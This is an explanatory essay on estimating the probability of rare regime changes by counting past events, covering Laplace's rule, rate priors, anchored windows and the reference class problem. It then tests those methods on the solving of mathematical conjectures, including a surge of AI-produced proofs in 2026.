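# Forecasting rare regime changes by counting past ones, and how the answer depends on what is counted

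## How a count of past events becomes a probability

A regime change is a lasting shift in the rate or rule by which a process runs. Farming replaced foraging, and thousands of years later industry changed how fast economies grow. Some people expect artificial intelligence that matches human abilities to bring another change of that size. Forecasters sometimes have to estimate the probability of a kind of change that has happened only a few times, or never. No accepted theory predicts when the next one will happen, so they often start by counting past events that seem comparable. They then use that count and the length of the period it covers to estimate the probability of another in the years ahead.

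When hundreds of events are on record, almost any method of turning the count into a probability implies that the future rate will be close to the past one. With few or no events, the result depends heavily on choices made before the calculation: what qualifies as an event, when to start counting, whether to measure the wait in years or some other quantity, and which other cases to pool with this one.

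### The sunrise and the rule of succession

The standard formula grew out of an argument about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called the next sunrise merely probable would look ridiculous, even though experience is our only assurance of it. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, answered Hume in an appendix, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later calculated a probability for the next sunrise. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) follows the debate from there into the twentieth century.

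Laplace's calculation starts with n trials, each with the same unknown chance p of success. Before seeing any of them, Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior, a prior being the distribution of belief one holds before the data. If S of the n trials succeed, the probability of that record for a given p is proportional to p^S (1−p)^(n−S). Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by this quantity, and the product, once rescaled to sum to one, is a beta distribution with parameters S+1 and n−S+1. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p over that distribution:

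∫ p^(S+1) (1−p)^(n−S) dp ÷ ∫ p^S (1−p)^(n−S) dp = (S+1)/(n+2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the last step uses the identity ∫ p^j (1−p)^k dp = j! k!/(j+k+1)!. The result is the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then takes the frequency. The imaginary success, or virtual success, keeps the estimate above zero for events that have never happened.

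Laplace took history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again. People have mocked the figure ever since, but they seldom quote his next sentence, where he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. Price had made a similar reservation, and the logician Augustus De Morgan later called such probabilities minimums that other knowledge may raise. All three meant the rule only for an observer who knows nothing except that the event has repeated.

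Applying the rule repeatedly gives the probability of a longer run. After n sunrises and no failures, the probability of m more in a row is (n+1)/(n+m+1), because the intermediate factors cancel. Zabell uses this to calculate a probability of 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years, given 5,000 years of past sunrises, correcting the German philosopher Bobeck's figure of 2/3. The result is very nearly 5,000/9,000, the number of past years divided by the total, so counting in days rather than years hardly affects it.

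### When time has no natural trials

Sunrises divide naturally into daily trials, but most events of interest have no natural unit of trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Epoch AI, 2022), Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists whose region has gone a decade without an earthquake and who want the chance of another quiet decade. Here a "success" is an earthquake. The first seismologist treats the decade as one trial. With n = 1 and S = 0, the rule gives an earthquake a chance of 1/3, so a quiet decade has a chance of 2/3. The second treats each year as a trial. The next year stays quiet with probability 11/12, the one after it with probability 12/13, and so on up to 20/21. Multiplying these gives a quiet decade a chance of 11/21, or 52%.

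If a quiet decade is divided into N equal periods, the probability that the next decade is also quiet is (N+1)/(2N+1). Dividing it into months gives 50.2%, and the result approaches one half as the periods get shorter. The evidence is the same in each calculation, but the prior differs. Before any data, a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. A uniform prior on the chance per year gives it 1/11, and one on the chance per month gives it 1/121. Assuming a uniform prior for months therefore means starting out nearly sure of an earthquake within ten years.

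The choice of time unit matters less when there are more past events and the forecast horizon is shorter. *Laws of Succession*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, gives the example of a coin that lands heads four times in a year. The probability that the coming week will pass without heads is 90.7% if the coin is tossed weekly, 90.8% if it is tossed daily and 90.9% if it is tossed every minute. The earthquake case has a much larger gap, between 2/3 and 1/2, because the record contains no events and the horizon is as long as the record.

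### From trials to rates

The remedy is to replace trials with a rate per unit of exposure, where exposure is whatever the waiting is measured in, usually years. The model is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate λ. The chance of exactly S events in a window of length T is then (λT)^S e^(−λT)/S!, and the chance of none in a further stretch of length t is e^(−λt).

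The rate is unknown, so it needs a prior. The convenient choice is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Multiplying it by the probability of the record yields another gamma distribution, with S+a in place of a and T+b in place of b. The parameter a therefore behaves like a number of events already seen, and b like exposure already watched. A forecaster with no prior knowledge sets b to zero. Averaging e^(−λt) over what remains gives

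P(no event in t) = ∫ λ^(S+a−1) e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(S+a−1) e^(−λT) dλ = (1 + t/T)^−(S+a)

where λ runs from zero to infinity. Each integral of the form ∫ λ^(k−1) e^(−λx) dλ equals Γ(k)/x^k, and the gamma functions Γ(k) cancel. Time enters only as the ratio t/T, so days and decades give the same answer, which is why Sevilla and Erdil call their rule time-invariant.

What remains is the choice of a. Three values have a pedigree:

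- With a = 1 the prior is flat in λ. This is Laplace's uniform prior carried to the limit of infinitely fine trials, and it adds one virtual success.
- With a = 1/2 the density is proportional to 1/√λ. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a general recipe for priors that stay the same however one rewrites the parameter, and for a Poisson rate the recipe gives this one.
- With a = 0 the density is proportional to 1/λ, which spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude: a rate between one and ten per century gets the same weight as a rate between one and ten per millennium.

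The following table gives the chance of at least one event in a coming period of the same length as the window (t = T).

| Events in the window (S) | a = 1 | a = 1/2 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 29% | no answer |
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The choice of prior hardly matters once five events have been observed, but with one event it moves the answer by 25 percentage points, and with none the scale-invariant prior breaks down. Setting S = 0 and a = 0 in the formula gives a probability of 1 that no event occurs, however long the horizon. This happens because a window without events is evidence against high rates only. The prior gives every order of magnitude the same weight, and infinitely many of them lie below any rate the record can exclude, so together they outweigh all the higher rates. Mathematically, the integral diverges at λ = 0. A single observed event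 multiplies the density by λ, which removes the divergence.

Sevilla and Erdil start with a = 0, arguing that a person who knows nothing about a rate should hold the same prior whatever the unit of time. Read strictly, that condition requires a density proportional to 1/λ. This is slightly stronger than what the seismologists needed, because under any of the three priors a change of units only multiplies the density by a constant, which cancels. Unit-invariance therefore rules out the naive use of Laplace's rule but doesn't determine how many virtual events to add.

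When no events have occurred in a record of length T, Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual success, which makes the probability of no event in the next t equal to (1 + t/T)^−1. They support this with the limit of Laplace's rule as trials become ever finer, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman, and with a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses with short computer programs. They recommend always adding the virtual success, because adding it only when there are no events would give the same forecast for no events as for one. They acknowledge that the addition makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule misleads where there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait. A better prior then has to come from outside knowledge, as in Tom Davidson's forecasts of human-level AI, which fix the probability of success on the first trial. The formula also fails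 when the record is very short and the horizon is distant, because the probability of an event approaches 1 as T approaches zero.

### Windows that begin with an event

So far the window has had a fixed start, but often it starts at the first recorded event. For example, Sevilla and Erdil find three pandemics on Wikipedia's list that killed more than 3% of humanity, the earliest being the Antonine Plague of the second century. Nobody knows from what date historians would have noticed such a pandemic, so it is natural to start counting at the first one.

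An anchored window is an observation window chosen to begin at one of the counted events. That first event was certain to be in the window whatever the true rate, so it carries no information about the rate and has to be left out of the count. Price made the same correction in the eighteenth century, leaving the first sunrise seen by a newcomer to the world out of his calculation because it shows only that sunrises are possible. With a virtual success added, the exponent for an anchored window is (S−1)+1, or S. For the pandemics, with an anchored window of about 1,850 years, the chance of another in the next century is 15%. Treating the same dates as a fixed window raises it to 19%.

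When an anchored window contains a single event, the real event drops out of the count and the virtual one takes its place, so the chance of nothing further in t is 1/(1 + t/T). This equals one half when t = T, so the median remaining wait equals the time already elapsed. This rule of thumb is called Lindy's law. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers and Lindy's delicatessen, and the blogger Scott Alexander has applied it to AI.

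Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that writers often confuse two versions of the law. In one, the mean remaining life equals the present age, and in the other, the median does. No distribution of lifespans satisfies both. Laplace's set-up yields the median version, in which something of a given age has a 1/3 chance of lasting to three times that age and a 1/4 chance of lasting to four times. Its mean remaining life is infinite, so a forecast from a single event should quote a median or a percentile. Each further event shortens the median wait, which falls to 0.41 of the window if the exponent is 2 and 0.26 if it is 3.

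Ord also explains why the expected wait lengthens with every quiet year under Lindy's law, even though a Poisson process has no memory. The rate is constant but unknown, so a long quiet spell shifts belief towards lower rates without changing the process. In Ord's example, a radioactive sample of unknown half-life does not become more stable as it ages, but a reasonable estimate of how long it will last keeps rising.

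The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula differently. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that his visit came at no special time in the Wall's history. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life, which would mean the Wall had between a third of its age and three times its age left, or 2.66 to 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years later. Gott's rule gives a thing of age T a chance of 1/(1+Y) of lasting at least a further YT. Setting Y = t/T gives the anchored one-event rule. A 95% interval for the remaining life runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For *Homo sapiens*, which Gott took to be 200,000 years old, this interval is 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

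Gott tested the method on the 44 plays running on and off Broadway on the day the first paper appeared. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within their predicted intervals. The physicist Carlton Caves thinks results like this prove very little, because in any collection of things picked without regard to age, half are in the first half of their lives, whatever the distribution of lifespans. But a forecaster looking at one particular thing knows its age, and *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) shows that the Copernican argument then no longer affects the forecast. The forecast depends instead on the prior for total duration, after ruling out the durations the thing has already exceeded.

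Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of the physics department and their households. Six were over ten years old, and Gott's rule gives each of them an even chance of reaching twice its age. For each of the six, Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, arguing that the rule applied to a dog drawn at random from the whole list. All six dogs died before doubling their ages, so Caves would have won every bet. This is compatible with Ord's view that the "Lindy estimate" is too high as often as too low over a whole population, and that for dogs or humans it is usually far off.

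Caves accepts the formula in one case, when the prior density for a total duration L is proportional to 1/L². This is the only prior that treats past and future alike and contains no time scale. A flat prior on a Poisson rate implies exactly this density, since ∫ λ e^(−λL) dλ = 1/L², so the condition Caves sets for Gott's rule is also the condition for the a = 1 rule with no events. Gott's own derivation starts from a density of 1/L, which corresponds to a = 0, and multiplies it by another 1/L for the chance of observing the phenomenon at its present age. Sevilla and Erdil note that assuming an observer at a random moment has the same effect as adding a virtual success. Caves considers that multiplication an error. Adding the virtual success therefore assumes that no known time scale governs the process, but one usually does govern human institutions. Caves's earlier *Predicting Future Duration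 from Present Age* (2000) cites the 30 years of a generation, over which loyalties and managements change.

### One question about Chile

Earthquakes in Chile show how much a forecast can change depending on which past years are counted, even when the question is the same. In July 2022, Sevilla and Erdil asked how likely Chile was to have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030, about 7.5 years ahead.

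If the forecaster knows only about the latest earthquake, in September 2015, the window is anchored and about seven years long, and the chance is 1 − 1/(1 + 7.5/7), or 51.7%. If the forecaster also knows about the earthquakes in April 2014 and February 2010, the gaps, rounded to whole years, are four years, then one, then seven without a further event. The probability of this record is the product of λe^(−4λ) and λe^(−λ) for the first two gaps and e^(−7λ) for the unfinished one, which is λ²e^(−12λ). With the 1/λ prior, the chance of no earthquake is (12/19.5)², and Sevilla and Erdil give the complement as 62.2% (62.1% is closer). Going back to 1906 gives 14 events in 116.5 years and a chance of 55.6%.

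The three figures do not follow a single rule. The first includes a virtual success. The other two leave it out, although the summary table in the same article includes one for every anchored window. Putting it back raises the exponent by one in both cases:

| Window opens | Events, counting the first | Length in years | Published chance | Chance with the virtual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 1 | 7 | 51.7% | 51.7% |
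| February 2010 | 3 | 12 | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| 1906 | 14 | 116.5 | 55.6% | 58.2% |

The middle row changes by more than 14 points and the bottom row by fewer than three. Sevilla and Erdil also apply Laplace's ordinary rule to the three-event case, with monthly trials, and get 76%. They attribute the difference from their own 62% to the weight that the scale-invariant prior gives to low rates. Equivalently, Laplace's rule adds a virtual success to the count, which their calculation does not.

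Even when the same counting rule is applied to both windows, they give different rates, and the prior does not cause the difference. Leaving out the anchoring event, the twelve-year window averages one earthquake every six years and the long window one every nine. The short window starts with a cluster of three earthquakes in under six years. The long window looks like the better guide, provided that the records are complete back to 1906 and the rate has not changed since, two conditions that the formula does not establish.

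### Four choices behind every count

For short horizons the whole apparatus reduces to something a forecaster can do in the head. When (S+a)t/T is small,

P(at least one event in t) ≈ (S+a) t/T

With two events in a century and a = 1, the chance for the coming year is about 3/100, or 2.9% when calculated exactly. The approximation is useless for Chile, where it would give nearly two, which is impossible for a probability. Choosing a value for each symbol requires judgement. Suppose, for example, that a volcano has erupted once in 100 years of records with a fixed start. With a = 1, the chance of an eruption next year is about 2%.

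The count S depends on the event definition, the test an occurrence must pass to be counted. If three minor eruptions also pass a looser test, S rises to 4 and the chance to 5%. This is consistent with the lower figure as long as the new forecast is for an eruption of any size. Using the looser count to forecast the next *major* eruption is a mistake, and an easy one to make when "major" isn't defined on a magnitude scale.

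T depends on the observation window. If monastery chronicles extend the record to 400 years and show no further eruption, the chance drops to 0.5%. If the window starts at the known eruption, the estimate needs the correction for anchoring. Starting the window when the records become reliable avoids this correction, but someone has to decide when that was.

Both t and T are amounts of exposure, which can be measured in years or in other units. Years are adequate for a volcano, but for a discovery the natural measure may be the work that people put in. Suppose a field is 100 years old, its number of researchers doubles every ten years, and it has not yet made some hoped-for discovery. In years, t/T for the next decade is 0.1, and the full formula with a = 1 gives a 9% chance of success. In researcher-years, the next decade will include about as much work as all the previous ones combined,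 so t/T is about 1 and the chance is about 50%. Every such forecast relies on the constant-rate assumption, that the chance of an event per unit of exposure is the same in the future as it was in the past. Choosing a measure of exposure therefore means choosing the quantity for which the rate stays constant.

The estimate also depends on the reference class, the set of cases treated as comparable to the one in question. If we pool the volcano with nine similar ones, each with a century of records, and the ten have erupted five times in total, the estimate for any one of them is (5+1)/1,000, or 0.6% per year. Pooling reduces the effect of the virtual success, which now adds one event to a thousand years of records instead of a hundred. This makes pooling attractive when a single case offers almost no data, but it requires assuming that all ten volcanoes erupt at the same rate.

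Once at least one event has been counted (S ≥ 1), the prior matters less than these four. Moving from a = 0 to a = 1 then at most doubles the short-horizon estimate, while the effect of changing the window or exposure has no such limit.

### The reference class problem

The last of the four choices has drawn the most attention from philosophers. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn observed that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. The frequency of an outcome differs from one class to the next. A particular flight belongs to the class of all aircraft flights, the class of flights by one make of aircraft, and the class of flights by one airline in the last ten years. Crashes are not equally common in the three classes, so it is unclear which frequency is the probability that this flight will crash.

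In 1949, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works tolerably for aircraft, but for rare events, a class narrow enough to resemble the case closely may have one member or none, which is too few for reliable statistics. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the difficulty isn't limited to those who define probability as frequency. People who define it in other ways also have to specify what a probability is conditional on, and the probability changes with the condition.

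*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) notes that no finite amount of data or computation can confirm that a reference class is perfectly uniform, because every possible way of dividing it would have to give parts with the same frequency as the whole. A forecaster with thousands of cases can at least test the divisions that seem to matter, but one who pools only four has to rely on an argument about what they have in common.

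### Objections to the rule itself

People have criticized the rule of succession for as long as they have used it. The statistician R. A. Fisher remarked that it is a theorem, so critics can fault only its application to cases that break its assumptions. Zabell groups the criticisms by the assumption they challenge.

Many criticized the uniform prior and the principle behind it, that possibilities are equally likely when one knows of no reason to prefer any. George Boole and Johannes von Kries produced examples in which the principle contradicts itself once the possibilities are described differently, and the example of the two seismologists descends from theirs. John Maynard Keynes asked whether a person who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic a probability of one half. Later work weakened the assumption but found no replacement that everyone must accept. The Cambridge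 logician W. E. Johnson derived a family of succession rules from weaker premises, but these rules still allow a, the number of imaginary observations per outcome, to be any positive number.

Others doubted whether nature resembles an urn from which observers draw balls. Johnson, and after him Bruno de Finetti, made progress on this objection by replacing the urn with exchangeability, the judgement that the order of successes and failures makes no difference to the probability of the record. De Finetti proved that anyone who makes this judgement about an unlimited series will, after a long enough record, expect the future frequency to be close to the past one, almost regardless of their prior. This is the method's best defence, but it helps little when there are only three data points. Order may also well matter for regime changes, since each one alters the conditions under which the next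 can occur. Venn had already pointed to cases in which past successes make further ones less likely.

A third complaint is that under a uniform prior, the probability that an endless series will contain no event is zero, however long the record without one. Zabell sees this as a hidden assumption, because the prior gives no weight to the possibility that the event cannot occur. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1919 to give that possibility some weight. If we start with a 10% chance that the event is impossible and spread the other 90% evenly over p, then after 100 trials without an event, the chance that it is impossible rises to 92%. The probability of an event on the next trial is then 0.08%, compared with about 1% under the plain rule. This issue does not arise for farming or earthquakes, which have already happened, but it does for anything that has yet to happen.

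The most thorough objection comes from the material theory of induction, which holds that facts about a particular domain justify an inductive inference and that no formal rule does so in every domain. On this view, the sunrise is a bad example because sunrises are not independent trials. They all occur while the Earth keeps turning, and none would occur after a cataclysm that stopped it. Someone worried about that would study the bodies that might hit the Earth instead of counting past sunrises. The rule does fit a device that picks a coin's bias uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and then tosses that coin, but few real problems are like that. Allowing every possible prior instead of choosing one doesn't help, because the answers then range from 0 to 1 and no record of past events can narrow them.

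Human mortality is a numerical example of the same point. US life tables give a 20-year-old man a 99.88% chance of surviving the year, or about three chances in a million of not waking on a given morning. After 20 years of waking every morning, the rule of succession puts that risk at one in 7,300, about forty times too high. For a 100-year-old woman, the tables imply a risk of about one in 1,000 each morning, while the rule gives one in 36,500. The rule ranks the two people in the wrong order because it assumes a constant unknown rate, so each morning survived lowers the estimated risk. Life tables correct this error with data from millions of other people who have already grown old. Forecasters of regime changes have no such table, so they need some other reason to believe that whatever produced the last few changes is still at work, at the same rate per unit of their chosen exposure.

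## Solving open problems in mathematics: a count that worked until 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the rule because we know the year each conjecture was stated and, usually, the year of any proof or refutation. A forecaster can therefore compare the predicted number of solutions with the actual number across hundreds of problems. A roughly constant rate fitted the record quite well until the second half of 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous problems by the dozen.

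### How long conjectures stay open

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, produced a widely used estimate of how long mathematical conjectures stay open. In 2014 it collected the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and, if it had been settled, when. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share of conjectures still open declines exponentially with age, with a half-life of 117 years. An exponential decline means that an open conjecture has the same chance of being settled each year regardless of its age, in this case ln 2/117, or 0.59% (about 1 in 170). Tom Davidson later used this figure in forecasting human-level AI.

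Many conjectures on the list were still open, so nobody knew how long they would last. AI Impacts handled them with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics. Suppose that 40 conjectures stayed open for at least 50 years and mathematicians solved one of them in its fifty-first year. The estimator multiplies the estimated share still open at 50 years by 39/40, then does the same kind of calculation at the next age at which a conjecture was solved. A conjecture that is 30 years old and still open counts as one of the open conjectures for its first 30 years and then leaves the calculation.

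The method can't correct for the way conjectures get onto Wikipedia. Bergal lists several biases. The estimated rate may be too high because people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, or too low because some conjectures become notable for being hard to solve. Few conjectures on the list are old enough to provide much evidence about the far end of the curve.

An earlier, disputed forecast lacked that treatment of open problems. In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the time taken to solve 18 problems to estimate in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. (P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) A reader objected that the sample left out problems that remained unsolved. Another objection, in a later letter, was that the number of mathematicians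 and the quality of their tools had changed too much for old waiting times to apply.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took up both complaints. They found dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia, 60 of them solved and 84 open. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year since 1850. This growth distorts the record because most conjectures are young and have had little time to be solved. Hisano and Sornette therefore simulated conjectures arriving at a growing rate, gave each a random time to proof, and looked for the distribution that best reproduced the real list. A constant 1% chance of proof each year did about as well as anything more complicated. They concluded that the data were too sparse, and the process too unsteady, to establish more than that. They also suspected that many conjectures solved within a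 few decades were missing from the list, since only problems that stay open for a while become famous.

Even so, they gave P versus NP, which is still open, a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. They describe this figure as taking the growth in mathematicians into account, but a flat 1% a year gives the same result over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, since 1 − e^(−0.53) is 41%. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. At a constant rate, those years don't affect the chance of a later solution, which is only 11% for the remaining twelve.

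### Laplace's rule on 206 conjectures

Nuño Sempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, posted on the blog Measure is unceasing in January 2023, describes a direct test of the rule. The data again came from Wikipedia, this time from its list of unsolved problems. Sempere dropped problems that were already solved, problems with too little text to trace, the section on combinatorial games and many conjectures about primes. Where several problems were equivalent, Sempere used the date of the oldest formulation. That left 206 conjectures.

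Each calendar year counts as one trial. If a conjecture has stood for n years, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n+2) of falling in the next one. Sempere simulated the whole list many times with these probabilities and got the following ranges for the number of conjectures solved:

| Years ahead | 90% interval | 98% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
| 5 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| 10 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

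Sempere planned to count the solutions after each of these periods and to trust the rule less in other fields if the number fell outside the 99% interval. The first period ended at the start of 2026, before the wave of AI results, so its count tests the rule under the old conditions. The five-year count, due in 2028, will include those results.

These forecasts are well above what the historical data suggest. At AI Impacts' rate, mathematicians would solve between three and four of the 206 conjectures in three years, which is below even the 98% interval. At Hisano and Sornette's 1%, they would solve six. The gap arises because the rule gives younger conjectures a higher chance of being solved. A 20-year-old conjecture gets 4.5% for the coming year, and the chance falls to 1 in 170 only when the conjecture is 168 years old. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was nearly that old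 at the start of 2026, so both methods gave it a chance of about 0.6% for the year.

A commenter on the post raised the problem of the two seismologists, asking why a trial should last a year and not a month. Sempere answered with the 20-year-old conjecture. Yearly trials give it a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%, of being resolved within the next year. Monthly trials give it a 1/242 chance each month, which comes to 4.8% over twelve months, or 4.7% if the rule is updated after each month. The commenter had thought the conjectures were new, and withdrew the objection. It would have been decisive for new conjectures, because yearly trials give a conjecture stated today a 50% chance of being resolved within a year, while monthly trials give it 92%.

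Other objections in the comments are harder to answer. One was that the rule fails for human lifespans, so its success with conjectures would be weak evidence that it works in other fields. Another reader wondered whether anyone had tried to square the circle in every year between antiquity and 1882, when it was proved impossible. A year in which nobody works on a problem is not a trial in the same sense as a year in which somebody does.

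The objection that mattered most in the end was that the conjectures might be correlated. If whatever makes one conjecture easier to solve makes the others easier too, then 206 conjectures are more like a single draw from a distribution of possible yearly rates than 206 separate tests. Sempere accepted this but still expected to learn something, and also admitted to liking the rule less than before because it may miss the inner structure of whatever it predicts.

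### The wave of 2026

In August 2026, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that many mathematicians saw a "phase transition" in what AI models could do in their subject. OpenAI had just announced ten advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 8 September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers.

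The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, volunteers had compiled it, confirmed with two separate tools that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and run it through several independent checkers. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

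*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

Since 32 exceeds the total for 1992–2025, that total was at most 31. Over 34 years this makes a rate of no more than 0.91 a year, so a constant-rate forecast for the next six months expected 0.46 of a solution. The older estimates, from different lists, point the same way:

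| Source of the rate | Chance per problem per year | Solutions expected from 100 problems in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal | 0.59% | 0.3 |
| Hisano and Sornette | 1% | 0.5 |
| djbinder, using the maximum of 31 | 0.9% | 0.46 |
| Sempere, from the middle of the three-year interval | 1.8% | 0.9 |

If all 100 of djbinder's problems were open in 1992, a rate of 1% a year would have predicted 29 solutions by the end of 2025, close to the maximum of 31. Someone who made that forecast in 1992 would have had good reason to trust the method 34 years later.

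The count then failed by too wide a margin for any adjustment to explain. In a Poisson process with a mean of 0.46, the chance of 32 or more events is about 3 in 10^47. That figure treats the rate as known. With a flat prior on the rate, updated on 31 events in 34 years, the chance rises to about 1 in 10^41. Even if every year had matched the old record of four, it would be only about 2 in 10^27. djbinder chose to measure these six months because so much had happened in them, which is a milder form of the anchoring problem, but the effect of that choice is negligible here because 34 years contain only 68 half-years.

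### Seven problems with a prize attached

In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven Millennium Prize Problems, offering a million dollars for the solution to each. The list is cleaner than Wikipedia's because experts chose the problems in advance and nobody has added or removed any. The observation window starts at the announcement rather than at a solution, so it needs no correction for anchoring. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in work he posted online starting in 2002.

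With one event in about 26 years and one virtual success, the chance of at least one solution in 2026 was 1 − (26/27)², or 7.3%. Laplace's original rule with yearly trials gives 2/28, or 7.1%. Without the virtual success, the chance is 3.7%. There were two solutions in 2026, and the first rule gave a 0.4% chance of two or more.

A 1-in-250 surprise does sometimes happen, and on its own it would not prove that the rate had changed. The list of 100 problems shows the change beyond doubt because it is long enough to establish the old rate well and to reveal the new one. Most of the regime changes that people want to forecast offer too few cases for this, as the list of seven does.

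Even for the Millennium problems, the answer depends on what counts as an event. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* lists three conditions for an award: publication in a refereed journal or similar outlet, a two-year wait, and broad acceptance by mathematicians. Perelman's prize came in 2010, more than seven years after his first paper. Someone counting prizes instead of proofs would have found one event by the end of 2025, estimated the same 4 to 7% chance of another in 2026, seen no prize and noticed nothing unusual. The change will show up in the prize count in 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps only in part, because OpenAI has said it will not seek the Navier–Stokes prize (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026).

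### How large was the break?

The size of the break depends on which list of problems is counted. Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of them less famous than those in djbinder's top 100, and an online database tracks their status. *Erdős problems in the AI era* compares snapshots of that database from September 2025 to 17 October 2026. In that time its maintainers marked 177 problems as resolved, and the resolved share rose from 35.5% to 47.2%. The first snapshot implies about 352 resolved problems. Even if mathematicians had solved all of those after Erdős died in 1996, they would have averaged only 12 a year, so the new pace is at least 13 times as fast.

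The timing also differs. The maintainers marked 80 Erdős problems as resolved between October 2025 and January 2026, but only 34 between June and mid-October 2026, when the more famous problems were starting to be resolved. These dates reflect database updates, which may come later than the results themselves. Still, someone counting resolved Erdős problems would have dated the change to late 2025, more than half a year before it appeared among the most-discussed problems. Someone counting only unresolved problems would have missed it, because the maintainers kept adding new ones and the number rose from 640 to 645.

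Papers mention a problem more once someone has solved it, so a ranking by mentions that includes the most recent papers will favour problems that have just been solved. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) avoids this by having language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that these results covered 90 of the top 500. That is 18% of the list from one company's release, compared with 32% of djbinder's top 100 from everyone in six months. At a rate of 1% a year, we would expect 2.5 of the 500 problems to be solved in half a year.

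Replacing the solved problems would hide the change here as well. ProofAtlas issues its list in editions and moves resolved problems into a separate archive. A forecaster who counted the solved entries in each new edition would always find almost none.

OpenAI describes 63% of its 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. If the share of full solutions is the same among the 90, about 57 of the top 500 problems were fully solved, and that is the number to compare with a historical rate for complete solutions. Counting special cases on both sides would shrink the break, because mathematicians were already solving many of them. ProofAtlas classes 243 of its 500 problems as open with subcases solved. Including special cases makes the old rate much higher but raises OpenAI's count by only 43%.

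| Events counted | Expected at the old rate | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-mentioned problems, six months | 0.46 | 32 | 70 |
| Top 500 by judged importance, all results in OpenAI's release | 2.5 | 90 | 36 |
| The same, full solutions only | 2.5 | about 57 | 23 |
| Erdős problems, 13 months | at most 13 | 177 | at least 13 |
| Millennium problems solved in 2026 | 0.04 | 2 | 52 |
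| Millennium Prizes awarded in 2026 | 0.04 | 0 | no break |

The second and third rows are rough because they use a rate from Wikipedia's conjectures and allow half a year for work that OpenAI published on one day. Errors in the 2026 results hardly affect them. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs within days and repaired 14. Excluding refutations wouldn't make the old forecast much more accurate either. Counterexamples make up 21% of OpenAI's results and, in djbinder's count, about a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

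The entries on these lists are not independent. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a broader family of functions. A list with separate entries for the two conjectures therefore counts one proof as two events. Most of the 32 solutions also share a cause, the new models, which is the correlation that Sempere's commenter had in mind. One could reasonably say that mathematics had a single event in 2026 and that the 32 solutions are its consequences.

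### Would another measure of exposure have helped?

Years may be the wrong unit to count. About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for a person working 2,000 hours a year. If the number of discoveries per hour of work had stayed constant while the hours multiplied, a forecaster who counted hours could have kept the constant-rate assumption.

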